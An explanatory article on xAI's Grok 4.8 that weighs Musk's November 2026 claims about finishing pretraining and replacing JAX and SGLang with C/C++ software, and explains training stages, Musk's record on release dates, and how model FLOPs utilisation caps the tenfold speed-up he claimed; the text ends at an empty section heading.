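# Grok 4.8 and xAI's rewrite of its AI software in C++

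## What Musk announced and how a model like Grok is built

Grok is a family of large language models, programs that produce text and computer code by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. It is developed by Elon Musk's company xAI and competes with OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Most people use Grok as a chatbot. Since 11 August 2026, xAI has also offered Grok Bot, an agent, which is a model that acts in a user's accounts and applications as well as answering questions. BASENOR's *Grok in August 2026* (2026) described Grok Bot as an early beta that ran on a persistent cloud computer and that xAI had opened to several paid plans by 21 August.

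SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has owned xAI since February 2026. The business became SpaceXAI in July, as SiliconANGLE reported in *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and later became SpaceXSI. Much of the press still called it xAI in November.

On Tuesday 10 November 2026 Musk used X, the social network he owns, to describe the state of the next model, Grok 4.8. The fullest accounts are EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) and a Chinese report from the same day, 快科技's *2.5万亿参数 马斯克再谈Grok 4.8大模型* (2026). Between them they attribute these claims to him:

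- Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had ended. The model had entered reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts.
- xAI had dropped JAX, Google's Python framework for numerical computing, and SGLang, an open-source program that serves a language model to many users at once.
- In their place the company had written its own software in the programming languages C and C++, covering RL and inference (the running of a trained model to produce output).
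- The team had extensively revised its data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model trains on example prompts and answers.
- Evaluation scores were rising as RL went on.
- Grok 4.8 was a major departure from Grok 4.7, but its current state did not impress him.
- Grok Bot users would start to get limited access later that week.

Musk gave the rewrite as one reason why Grok 4.8 had taken longer; 快科技 had expected it at the end of October. 快科技 paraphrased him as saying that the model was not yet stunning, but that xAI was now rebuilding the foundations properly and the model would turn into something special. He also admitted that it would fall short of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which he called "a masterpiece", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He said Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

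Musk's posts are the only source for these claims. No technical report accompanied them, and on 29 November, nearly three weeks later, *xAI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Big Hat Group, still found no public model identifier, price, benchmark result or release date. EconoTimes and 快科技 both repeat the same posts, so their agreement confirms what Musk wrote but not whether the software works as he described.

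The unflattering remarks are probably the easiest to believe, because a chief executive has little to gain from inventing a shortfall against a rival. Musk also promised that xAI would never tune Grok for benchmarks; 快科技, however, suggested that he was preparing an excuse in case the scores disappointed. The rising scores are the least informative item on the list, because RL exists to raise scores, neither outlet names a test or gives a figure, and scores can rise for weeks from a poor start.

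### Tokens, parameters, GPUs and the stack

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and combines these lists with its parameters, the numbers it stores, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters.

Musk gave Grok 4.8's size as 2.5 trillion parameters. 快科技 gives 1.5 trillion for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 and an estimated 2.1 trillion for Grok 4.7, which would make Grok 4.8 about a fifth larger than its predecessor. These figures are totals, but many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. That fraction determines much of the cost of running a model, and the reports don't include it.

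The arithmetic runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out thousands of multiplications at once. A model this large needs many of them. If each parameter takes two bytes, a common format, then 2.5 trillion parameters take up five terabytes. Just storing the model would require 18 GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, which is large by 2026 standards, and would leave almost no memory for computation. Training needs several times as much memory because the software also stores running statistics on each parameter, and developers spread a big run over many thousands of chips so that it finishes within months.

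The stack is all the software between the model's mathematical description and those chips. At the top, a researcher writes the model's layers as formulas. Programs further down divide the work among the GPUs, move numbers between them and send each chip its instructions. JAX covers much of the stack for training. The researcher writes Python, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the hardware. SGLang manages a model in use, grouping incoming requests to keep the GPUs busy.

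Both are general tools that many organisations use for many kinds of model. C and C++ are older languages that give the programmer largely direct control over memory and timing. A company that writes its own stack in them can fit the code closely to its own models and machines, but it also has to find its own bugs and build every feature that users of a shared tool would get from others.

### One coding question, from pretraining to the answer

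Suppose a user asks Grok for a Python function that returns the second-largest number in a list, counting repeated numbers once. For the list 3, 5, 5, the right answer is 3. A tempting but wrong solution, `sorted(numbers)[-2]`, sorts the list and takes the second number from the end, which is 5.

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous amount of text, including a lot of Python. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. The error is about 1.39 if that probability was 25%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and zero if it was 100%. The software then works out which small change to each parameter would have lowered the error, makes those changes, and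 moves on to the next batch of text.

After training on trillions of tokens, the model can complete Python functions fluently, but it is still an awkward assistant. Given the question about the second-largest number, it may well write another exercise instead of answering, because exercises often follow one another in textbooks. If Musk's claim that pretraining had ended is correct, Grok 4.8 had reached at least this stage.

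xAI has put an extra step here before. According to the company's own release note, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), that model went through a longer "supplemental training run" than Grok 4.5, on curated model-generated material about reasoning and technical concepts and on high-quality engineering data. Only then came SFT and RL. Whether Grok 4.8 had a similar run, and whether Musk counts such a run as pretraining, the reports of his November statement leave open.

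SFT uses much the same arithmetic on far less text, chosen more carefully. A training example might pair the question about the list with a correct function and a sentence explaining how it treats repeats. For an agent, the example is a trajectory, a longer record of a whole task that includes the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the corrections it made. The model learns to produce similar answers, including their faults. If enough examples contain `sorted(numbers)[-2]` where the user wanted repeats removed, the model learns this mistake.

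Developers now often have an existing model write these examples. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI had Grok 4.5 regenerate the trajectories at various levels of reasoning effort, in various agent harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools), and across subjects such as science, software engineering and office work. Model-based checks then filtered out problematic records. Musk's claim about revised data is about this stage. If xAI kept the order it used for Grok 4.6, it trained Grok 4.8 on the revised examples before RL began.

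In RL the model has to find answers itself instead of copying them. Suppose it samples eight attempts at the function, and a test program runs each one on several lists, including 3, 5, 5. Three attempts pass and score 1, and five fail and score 0. One widely used method subtracts the group's average, 0.375, from each score, which leaves the passing attempts at plus 0.625 and the failing ones at minus 0.375. The training software then raises the probability of the tokens in the passing attempts and lowers it for those in the failing ones, in proportion to these adjusted scores. It repeats this over a very large number of tasks.

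The result depends on the scoring, which seems to have caused problems for Grok 4.7. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) tentatively attributed that model's delay to an RL penalty on long responses that was too heavy. The model gave up early on hard tasks and did not check its work rigorously. With the list question, such a penalty would favour a quick `sorted(numbers)[-2]` over a longer answer that tests the function on a list with repeats and finds the error.

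For Grok 4, released in July 2025, xAI used as much computing for RL as for pretraining, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025). xAI has given no such ratio for Grok 4.8. If the ratio was similar, about half of the computing remained when pretraining ended, which seems at odds with the promise of access within days. The promise makes sense if RL had already been running for some time by 10 November, or if Grok Bot users were to receive a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model that developers can save at any point in training.

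Inference begins when the user asks for the function. The server turns the request into tokens, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats until the function is complete. The model's parameters don't change during this process. In Grok Bot, the output may include a command to run the function, and the result of that command is added to the model's input as text. Musk's promise of limited access and the removal of SGLang both concern inference.

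Removing SGLang also affects RL, because generating the eight sampled attempts is itself inference. An RL system needs one program to generate attempts and another to compute the changes to the parameters, and it repeatedly passes the updated parameters back to the first program. SGLang ordinarily generates the attempts, and JAX can compute the changes. Neither EconoTimes nor 快科技 reports how xAI had divided the work, but this arrangement is the most likely reason Musk named both programs when he described a rewrite for RL and inference.

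### What had finished, and what ran on the new code

"Finished training" is ambiguous for a model that has completed pretraining but not RL, and Musk's usage has added to the confusion. On 14 September he said that Grok 4.8 would complete its training that week and start RL, as IT之家 reported. "Training" there can only mean pretraining, since RL is also training. According to the clearer November statement, pretraining was over and RL was under way. The parameters were therefore still changing, and nobody inside or outside xAI could yet have tested the final model.

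Which stages ran on the new software is less clear. In May 2026 Musk said that a training stack written entirely in C had replaced JAX, and that the inference software would follow. BestHub's *SpaceX Switches Large‑Model Training Stack from JAX to C, Claiming Ten‑fold Speedup* reported that Grok 5 was already training on it. In September he said that Grok 4.8 was training on a brand-new C++ stack. He expected RL to start only later that week, so this was a claim about pretraining. A day later, IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) repeated the description of the model, but it was recapping the earlier story and doesn't independently confirm it.

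The November claim covers different ground. EconoTimes ties the C and C++ systems to RL and inference, and 快科技 writes of the entire RL and inference stack. Neither account puts pretraining on the new code. The case that Grok 4.8's pretraining used it therefore rests on the September post, with some support from what Musk had said about Grok 5 in May. (The change from C to C++ to both matters little. C++ grew out of C, and large programs commonly mix the two.)

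These statements are consistent if xAI rewrote its pretraining software first and its RL and inference software afterwards. Companies often keep separate programs for pretraining and RL, so the RL software could have stayed on JAX for months after pretraining had moved off it. That would explain why xAI still had JAX to remove by November after apparently dropping it by May. It is also possible that the earlier posts described the rewrite as further along than it was, and that some or all of Grok 4.8's pretraining still used the old framework. Nothing in Musk's posts or xAI's publications rules this out.

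How much the rewrite could have contributed to the model depends on whether pretraining used the new code. Faster pretraining software lets a developer train a larger model, or train on more text, in the same number of weeks. If only RL and inference moved to the new code, the rewrite played no part in producing the 2.5-trillion-parameter model that came out of pretraining, and any benefit has to come from more or better RL and from cheaper, quicker answers.

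The split between pretraining and RL might also explain part of the delay. In September Musk expected RL to begin within days. Eight weeks later he presented it as the model's new phase and named the rewrite as one reason for the wait. The model may have finished pretraining before its RL software was ready, or pretraining may have overrun.

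## Promised and actual dates from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.8

Musk gave release dates for several Grok models in 2026, usually on X and usually only days or weeks ahead. Three of those models had come out by the end of September. Comparing his dates with the actual releases shows roughly how far off he tends to be and how unusual the delay to Grok 4.8 was.

SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026), xAI's log for developers, lists the releases of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September. On another xAI page, the list of announcements alongside SpaceXSI's *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) dates the Grok 4.5 launch post to 16 July. Axios' *Scoop* covered the launch on 8 July, so the earlier date is almost certainly right.

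| Model | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Spring 2026 | Late May | Came out 8 July | At least 38 |
| Grok 4.5 | 25 May | Two to three weeks (8 to 15 June) | Came out 8 July | 23 to 30 |
| Grok 4.6 | 28 July | Around 7 August | Came out 12 August | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | Early September | Ten days (about 12 September) | Came out 21 September | 9 |
| Grok 4.8, start of RL | 14 September | That week (by 20 September) | Musk announced on 10 November that RL was under way | Up to 51 |
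| Grok 4.8, general release | Mid-November | One to two weeks after a limited release (about the end of November) | Still unreleased on 6 December | About 7 so far |

### How much to add to a date

Musk's forecast of 25 May was his second for Grok 4.5. His spring schedule began with Grok 4.4, a one-trillion-parameter model. ITPUB's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI as xAI Unveils Two Trillion‑Parameter Models* put Grok 4.4 in early May and Grok 4.5 three weeks later. The technology site Noqta (2026) also gave late May as the original target for Grok 4.5. On 25 May, with that target close, Musk forecast another two to three weeks. xAI had the model in a private beta in June and released it in July.

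Grok 4.5's release date varied by user. Developers could use it from 8 July through xAI's API, the interface that lets other programs call the model, but developers in the EU did not get access until 17 July. The model reached grok.com, X and the phone apps on 22 July, so phone users got it 37 to 44 days later than was forecast on 25 May.

Musk gave three forecasts for the release of Grok 4.7. He first promised it "a few weeks later" than Grok 4.6, as quoted in Mullick's *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (2026). In early September he said it would launch in ten days, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. On 12 September, the day it was due, he asked for a few more days because of a suspected fault in its RL, as reported in 鞭牛士Bianews' *马斯克宣布Gork 4.7延迟发布* (2026). Grok 4.7 came out nine days later.

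Measured from the day of each forecast, the actual waits were between one and a half and about three times as long as Musk said:

- Grok 4.6 took 15 days instead of ten.
- Grok 4.7 took 19 days instead of ten, counting from the early September forecast.
- Grok 4.5 took 44 days instead of 14 to 21, counting from 25 May.

The delay was worse for an earlier model, Grok 4.20. *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks* (Çelebi, 2025) reported Musk's forecast on 8 December 2025, and the model reached the API 92 days later, on 10 March 2026. App users may have had it sooner, so the delay could be shorter.

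Doubling the wait is a reasonable first guess for a model that Musk expects within a few weeks, but it rests on only three releases in one summer. A fixed slip of about a week would fit the two ten-day forecasts just as well. Three cases also can't show whether larger models slip more. Grok 4.6 had the smallest delay, but it was the easiest of the three to produce, since it built on a model that xAI had already released. The sample may be biased too, because news sites have more reason to write about a date Musk missed than one he kept.

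Still, xAI did release all three models, each within about a month of the last date Musk had given. Grok 4.4 was probably never released. It appears in neither xAI's developer log nor its list of announcements, and xAI had moved on to Grok 4.5 by 10 August, when MindStudio updated *xAI's Grok Roadmap* (2026). But both of xAI's lists also omit the Grok 4.3 beta, which did exist, so they could have omitted a small test of Grok 4.4 too.

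Musk also made predictions about quality. He said in September that Grok 4.7 would surpass all existing models, and that he would be surprised if any model beat it at real-world engineering. In the comparison xAI published with SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already out when he said this, scored higher on two of seven tests, including the software engineering test DeepSWE (72.7% to 71.0%). Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led on another coding test by 51.8% to 46.3%. Grok 4.7 was competitive, but it was late and fell short of what he had promised. His forecast that Grok 5 will overtake Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months could also prove wrong about both timing and quality.

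### A new model every month

In June, while Grok 4.5 was still in private beta, xAI planned to release new models trained from scratch every month through the end of 2026, Noqta reported. Training from scratch starts pretraining with untrained parameters and produces a new base model, the version of a model that exists before SFT and RL. Training an existing base model further costs much less. AI companies often do this, as Deutscher (2026) noted in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.

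xAI released a new text model in July, August and September, at intervals of 35 and 40 days. That is close to monthly. It then released none in October or November, and by 6 December, 76 days after Grok 4.7, there was still no successor.

Grok 4.6, released in August, doesn't meet the stricter promise. SpaceXAI described it as building on Grok 4.5, and both have 1.5 trillion parameters. The change was in the training done after the base model. Grok 4.7 had a new, larger base. If Grok 4.5 also counts as new, as its size suggests, xAI released two models trained from scratch in the five months from July to November.

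Reusing the base did users no obvious harm. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine benchmarks, against 56 for Grok 4.5. xAI could therefore have released useful models every month without a new base each time. The reports don't explain why it promised a new base for each release, which is harder to deliver.

xAI could produce a new model from scratch every month, even if each took several months, as long as the training runs overlapped. According to MindStudio, xAI was training seven models at once in the spring on Colossus 2, its supercomputer in Memphis. One was a video model, and the others ranged from one trillion to ten trillion parameters. Musk's later remarks are also consistent with overlapping runs. On the day Grok 4.6 came out, he said that the initial training of Grok 4.7 was already complete, according to Latent Space's *SpaceXAI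 Grok 4.6 and Grok @Bot* (2026). A month later, with Grok 4.7 still unreleased, he said Grok 4.8 was days from finishing its initial training. If he was right both times, xAI was finishing a new base model roughly every five or six weeks, and the later stages of training were delaying the releases. If Grok 4.8 instead finished its initial training in November, the interval was closer to three months.

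### Sizes and version numbers

Grok's reported size has grown fivefold since Grok 4.2, which Musk said had 0.5 trillion parameters. It grew by about 20% from Grok 4.7 to Grok 4.8, less than the 40% increase from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7.

These parameter counts come from Musk. Latent Space called the 1.5 trillion for Grok 4.6 "confirmed", but xAI's launch announcements for Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 don't include a count, and outsiders can't count the parameters of a model that runs only on xAI's servers. Musk expected Grok 4.7 to be slightly slower to serve than Grok 4.6 because of its size, yet SpaceXAI offered it at the same price and speed. This doesn't show that the reported size is wrong, because SpaceXAI could have improved its serving software, used more hardware per user, or chosen a design that uses a similar number of parameters for each token.

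Earlier in July, Musk had expected Grok 4.6 to have about 2 trillion parameters. By 28 July he was giving 1.5 trillion for Grok 4.6 and 2.1 trillion for Grok 4.7. The sizes and timing suggest that xAI moved the larger model back one number and used the name Grok 4.6 for an improved Grok 4.5, though Musk did not announce this. "About 2 trillion" could be 2.1 trillion rounded down, and a model that had finished its initial training by 12 August must have been well under way in July.

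If the inference is right, the five-day delay to Grok 4.6 makes the forecast look more accurate than it was. A model with that name came out almost on time, but the larger model originally meant to be Grok 4.6 came out 40 days later as Grok 4.7. Parameter counts are therefore a better guide than version numbers to whether a promised model has arrived.

### The 57 days before the RL announcement

On 14 September, IT之家 reported that Grok 4.8 would begin RL that week. Musk announced that it had entered RL on 10 November, 57 days after that report. The delay was at most 51 days, because a start on Sunday 20 September would still have been on time. It may have been much shorter, since the reports don't give a starting date.

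Musk seems to have offered no explanation during the delay, but he did comment on the model in early October. *Grok 4.8* (Schock, 2026), relaying the site TestingCatalog, paraphrased him as saying that most requests to Grok Bot were simple and that an especially fast variant of Grok 4.8 would handle them. The German wording leaves open whether that variant was already answering requests or would do so later. If it was already in use, xAI had a working version of some Grok 4.8 model a month before the November announcement, and "Grok 4.8" covered more than one model. If he was describing a plan, we can't infer anything about progress from the remark. xAI's October releases don't settle the question, since they included a voice model and new moderation controls but no text model.

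Musk did not blame the rewrite until 10 November, and EconoTimes does not estimate how many days it or the work on the SFT data added. The rewrite is a plausible cause of the delay, but in September Musk expected RL to start within days. If he thought then that the new RL software was nearly ready, the rewrite overran. Otherwise he must have planned to start on the old software, in which case xAI decided after 14 September to wait for the rewrite and the delay was partly a choice.

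Some delay was likely in any case, since Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 were also late. Musk blamed the last delay to Grok 4.7 on how xAI had set up its reinforcement learning. Competition for computing power is another possible cause. Axios noted in July that xAI was leasing capacity to Anthropic and Google and might have to choose between their needs and its own, but nobody has tied that choice to Grok 4.8, and Musk did not mention it.

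In mid-November he also forecast a limited release to some Grok Bot users, followed by one to two weeks of polishing. That period had passed by 6 December, when Schock found no official date or price and described a rumour of a release on 9 December. The rumour came from a person on X who posted a teaser image with a large, pale "9" in one corner and took the number as a date.

Grok 4.7 is a slightly better basis for an estimate. It came out at least 40 days after its initial training ended. If Grok 4.8 had taken 40 days from 20 September, it would have come out on 30 October, close to when the Chinese press had expected it. Counting from 10 November gives 20 December. The December date could be too late, because Grok 4.8 had already reached RL by 10 November, or too early, because xAI was running RL on software it had only just written.

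## What replacing JAX can gain in training speed

In May 2026, months before he expected Grok 4.8, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had almost finished version 1.0 of a training stack in C, and that it could be more than ten times as fast as JAX on large training runs. According to Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python*, the code also included a little C++. Musk said the approach gets close to "bare metal", meaning code that controls the hardware through few general-purpose layers.

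SpaceX was writing the software for one cluster, with 220,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs and network cards that carry 800 gigabits per second. Musk called the speed-up "potential" and gave no measurement, according to a Hacker News comment that quotes him in full. BestHub was less cautious and reported that Grok 5 was already training on the new stack.

A tenfold gain would cut a 100-day pretraining run to ten days. Whether xAI can achieve that depends mostly on how much of its chips' capacity it was wasting before the rewrite.

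### How JAX turns Python into work for the chips

xAI has used JAX from the start. Glenn's Digital Garden's *JAX* (2025), a page of notes on AI infrastructure, records that the company trained its first model, Grok-1, with it. When xAI announced Grok in November 2023, it described a custom stack built on JAX, the programming language Rust, and Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines. So xAI already had plenty of its own code around JAX, and some of the slowness may have been there.

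When a program first calls a model layer written as a Python function, JAX passes in stand-ins called tracers, which have an array's shape and number format but none of its values. Python runs the function once, and JAX records every operation on the tracers. JAX's *Key concepts* demonstrates this with SELU, a function that some neural networks apply to each number passing through them. SELU is one line of Python, which JAX records as six steps: a comparison, an exponential, a multiplication, a subtraction, a choice between two results and a final multiplication.

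Training requires the derivative of the error with respect to each parameter, which is the rate at which the error changes as that parameter changes. JAX works through the list of recorded steps in reverse, applies the known derivative of each one, and produces a second list of steps for calculating all the derivatives. The researcher therefore only has to write the forward calculation.

Both lists then go to JAX's compiler, XLA, which merges steps where it can. If the GPU carried out SELU's six steps separately, it would read numbers from memory and write results back at every step. XLA can combine the six steps into a single program that reads each number once, does all the arithmetic and writes only the final result.

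For a large model, XLA also has to spread the work over many chips. The researcher specifies how to split each array, such as by storing an eighth of a parameter table on each of eight chips. XLA then gives each chip its share of the calculation and adds communication wherever one chip needs another's results. If each of the eight chips has calculated part of a sum, XLA adds a step to exchange the parts and total them.

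After that first call, Python has little left to do. *Decipher JAX's Tracing and JIT Compilation* explains that a JAX program can queue a large amount of work for the chips without waiting for the results. If a training step keeps the chips busy for five seconds and Python needs a few milliseconds to request it, Python can prepare the next request while the chips work, which adds almost no time. Python's slowness therefore can't explain a large gain. To be much faster, the C software has to organise the chips' work better than XLA did, or remove faults elsewhere in xAI's old system.

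### The ceiling on any speed-up

Chip makers quote each chip's peak rate in floating-point operations (FLOPs) per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the share of that peak used for calculations strictly required to train the model. A common estimate of those calculations is six operations per training token for each parameter the model uses on that token: two to process the text and four to compute the derivatives. MFU counts a calculation only once, even if the software repeats it to save memory.

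MFU = necessary operations per second ÷ (number of chips × peak rate per chip)

Rearranging this gives the length of a training run:

training time = total necessary operations ÷ (number of chips × peak rate per chip × MFU)

If the model, data, chips and number format stay the same, new software can speed up training only by raising the MFU. The speed-up is the new MFU divided by the old one. Since MFU can't exceed 100%, the speed-up can't exceed 1 divided by the old MFU. A developer starting at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5, and a tenfold gain requires a starting MFU of 10% or less.

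| Starting MFU | Speed-up if the new software reaches 40% | If it reaches 80% | Ceiling (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 11% | 3.6 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 40% | None | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Even an MFU of 80% is optimistic. The figure comes from *xAI and 10X Training* (Costello, 2026). Costello's company, Ceramic, sells training software and claims to exceed 80%. Its published test trained a model with 8 billion parameters on eight GPUs, which is far easier than keeping 220,000 busy. Costello estimated that other developers reach about 40% on Nvidia's older H100 chips, with some close to 50%, and calculated that Musk's hope of a more than tenfold speedup implied a starting MFU below 8%.

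xAI's MFU does seem to have been very low. In April 2026 Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who had become xAI's president, told staff in a memo that training performance was "embarrassingly low" and that the company planned to improve it significantly within two months, as reported in Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* put the MFU at around 11%, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to get past 40%, but that 11% was appallingly low.

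The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave a figure below 10%, in a post carried by PulseAugur's *xAI's Grok framework replaces NVIDIA JAX GPUs for major customer*. The post said "reportedly", so SemiAnalysis may have been repeating the same leak. Musk's "over an order of magnitude" is possible on equal terms only if the figure is below 10%, because at 11% the maximum speedup is 9.1 times.

Musk may not have meant a comparison on equal terms. Nvidia's GPUs do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so a new stack that also switched to 8-bit could double the maximum speedup. JAX may also have run below 11% on the largest jobs, which were the ones Musk was talking about. But xAI could in principle have switched to 8-bit in JAX, so that part of the gain would come from the number format rather than from replacing JAX.

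It is also unclear what the 11% covers. A Hacker News commenter suggested that heavy use of RL would explain such a low number, which is plausible because RL involves generating text, and that leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. If the memo averaged pretraining and RL, xAI's pretraining was more efficient than 11% and had less to gain. Digital Citizen's *xAI reportedly uses only a small part of its huge NVIDIA GPU* converted the figure into about 60,000 working GPUs out of more than half a million, but that confuses MFU with the share of GPUs in use, since a GPU can run all day at an MFU of 11%. The article's figures for Meta and Google, about 43% and 46%, match those the two companies published for Llama 3 in 2024 and PaLM in 2022, so they are poor evidence of what either company achieves now.

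I read the table to mean that, if the leak was right, xAI could have trained models three or four times as fast just by catching up with its competitors.

### Where the lost time goes

Chips spend much of this time communicating. After each batch of text, chips that have processed different parts of it must combine their derivatives before they can update the parameters. Chips that hold different parts of the model also exchange intermediate results many times per batch. These transfers add little time if the chips can calculate something else meanwhile, so the programmer has to find work that doesn't depend on the numbers being transferred and schedule it during the transfer. XLA does some of this automatically. Costello recommends working out in advance how long every calculation and transfer takes and fixing the schedule by hand.

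Pipeline parallelism, which Musk said the new stack used heavily, leaves chips idle for a different reason. Each group of chips holds a consecutive block of the model's layers, and the software feeds the batch through in small pieces. The last group is idle until the first piece reaches it. With p groups and m pieces, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle for (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1) of the time. With 16 groups, that is 48% for 16 pieces and 19% for 64. Better schedules reduce the idle time further.

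Using more pieces means either enlarging the batch or making each piece smaller, and both have drawbacks. A larger batch raises MFU, but the model gets fewer updates from the same amount of text. Costello warns that beyond a certain batch size, the extra text adds almost nothing to each update, so a developer can report a high MFU while wasting much of its computation. A higher MFU therefore speeds up learning only if the batch size is sensible.

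Small pieces, on the other hand, leave each GPU short of work, especially in models that divide many of their parameters into "experts" and send each token to only a few of them. In Costello's example, a GPU processes 128 tokens at a time and each expert receives one in 32 of them, or four. Fetching an expert's parameters from memory takes so long that the GPU needs about 256 tokens to make each fetch worthwhile. Nvidia connects 72 GPUs in one rack with very fast links. If all 72 pool their tokens, each expert gets 288. Software written for that rack can use this arrangement, which is probably the sort of thing Musk meant by mapping the code to the cluster.

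Breakdowns also slow training. Meta reported in 2024 that its Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a job on 220,000 GPUs would stop about every 14 minutes. Meta still kept its run productive more than 90% of the time by restarting quickly. xAI could use its rewrite in C to make restarts faster, though the rewrite wouldn't prevent hardware failures. Developers often leave time lost to interruptions out of MFU, which makes figures from different companies harder to compare.

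Mixed hardware is another possible cause at xAI. Tom's Hardware blamed the mix of chip types in Colossus 1, xAI's older supercomputer, for its inefficiency at training. When thousands of chips must finish a step together, the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Moving the same JAX code to a uniform cluster of GB300s could have raised MFU without the rewrite.

Costello estimated the gains from five of the recommended changes. Dropping automatic differentiation, merging operations by hand, timing the network explicitly and avoiding one common way of splitting layers would each add about 10%, and postponing less urgent work would add another 5%. If these gains compound, training becomes about 1.5 times as fast. If Costello meant percentage points of MFU, they would raise a developer's MFU from 40% to 85%, slightly more than doubling the speed. Both results are far below a tenfold gain, which would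 require xAI's old software to have had some much bigger fault. Fixing that fault might not have required abandoning JAX.

### What hand-written code has achieved elsewhere

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried a small version of this in 2024 with llm.c, a program that trains GPT-2 in C and CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. He compared it with PyTorch, the most widely used Python framework for AI. By his measurements, llm.c was about 46% faster than the stable release at the time but only about 7% faster than the newest test version, so PyTorch users could get most of the benefit by updating. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and llm.c ran on few GPUs, so the test is weak evidence about communication across a huge cluster. But it suggests that C has only a small advantage over a framework that already runs well.

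DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is a better comparison for large models. Training its 671-billion-parameter V3 model required sending so much data between machines that communication took about as long as calculation. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own kernels, the programs that run on the GPU itself, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication so that the transfers could happen during the calculations. Perfectly overlapping two equally long tasks halves the total time. In February 2025 DeepSeek released a version of the communication code as DeepEP, which programmers can call from Python. A company can write the slowest parts by hand and keep a framework for the rest, and JAX also accepts hand-written kernels.

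DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to estimate its training MFU. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token, and pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours. At six operations per parameter per token, each GPU performed about 343 trillion useful operations per second. This is about 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak, or 17% of its 8-bit peak, and DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in 8-bit. The MFU looks ordinary even though the kernel work was very skilled.

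xAI could support its own claim by publishing the same handful of numbers for a run on the old stack and one on the new. It would also have to say which peak it used. If the leaked 11% compared 16-bit work with the 8-bit peak, for example, the true figure was 22% and the ceiling was about 4.5.

A developer can make larger gains by changing the model as well as the software. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argued on the Sequoia Capital podcast *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that fitting the model, the kernels and the chips to one another can turn several twofold improvements into a hundredfold one. The MFU ceiling doesn't limit these gains, because a redesigned model needs different calculations. But they also tie the model to the hardware. Patel gave the example of DeepSeek, which shaped its model's experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, with the result that the model runs poorly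 on Google's TPUs.

### What xAI gives up

JAX runs on both Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and the people who maintain JAX and XLA do much of the work of supporting new chips. With its own stack, xAI has to do that work itself. Code written specifically for 220,000 GB300s will need changes for Nvidia's next generation, and possibly much larger changes for SpaceX's own chips. SpaceX plans to make AI chips at Terafab, according to Analytics Insight's *SpaceX Flags In-House GPU Plan as AI Spending Surges*, but has not said what type they will be or when production might begin. If they are years away, as seems likely, tying the code to Nvidia's chips may not be much of a drawback for now.

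I worry about slower experiments more in the work before the final training run than in the run itself. In JAX, a researcher trying a new kind of layer writes the forward calculation and gets the derivatives automatically. Without automatic differentiation, someone also has to write the reverse calculation and fit it into a schedule tuned for the old layer. Costello, who favours this approach, concedes that it makes code "fragile, hard to maintain, and likely to confuse". One compromise is to test ideas in JAX on small models and write only the winning design in C. The company then has to maintain two versions and make sure they give the same results.

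It also needs people who understand the code. Business Insider reported that by April 2026, eight of the engineers who had founded xAI with Musk had left since January, and the company had just given several teams new leaders. New employees may well know JAX already, but they have to learn xAI's private C stack after they join. Still, the old system was also partly private, and the staff who left took their knowledge of it with them. Since xAI had to rebuild its training team anyway, this was perhaps a less bad time than most to replace the software.

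### How AI coding agents change the cost

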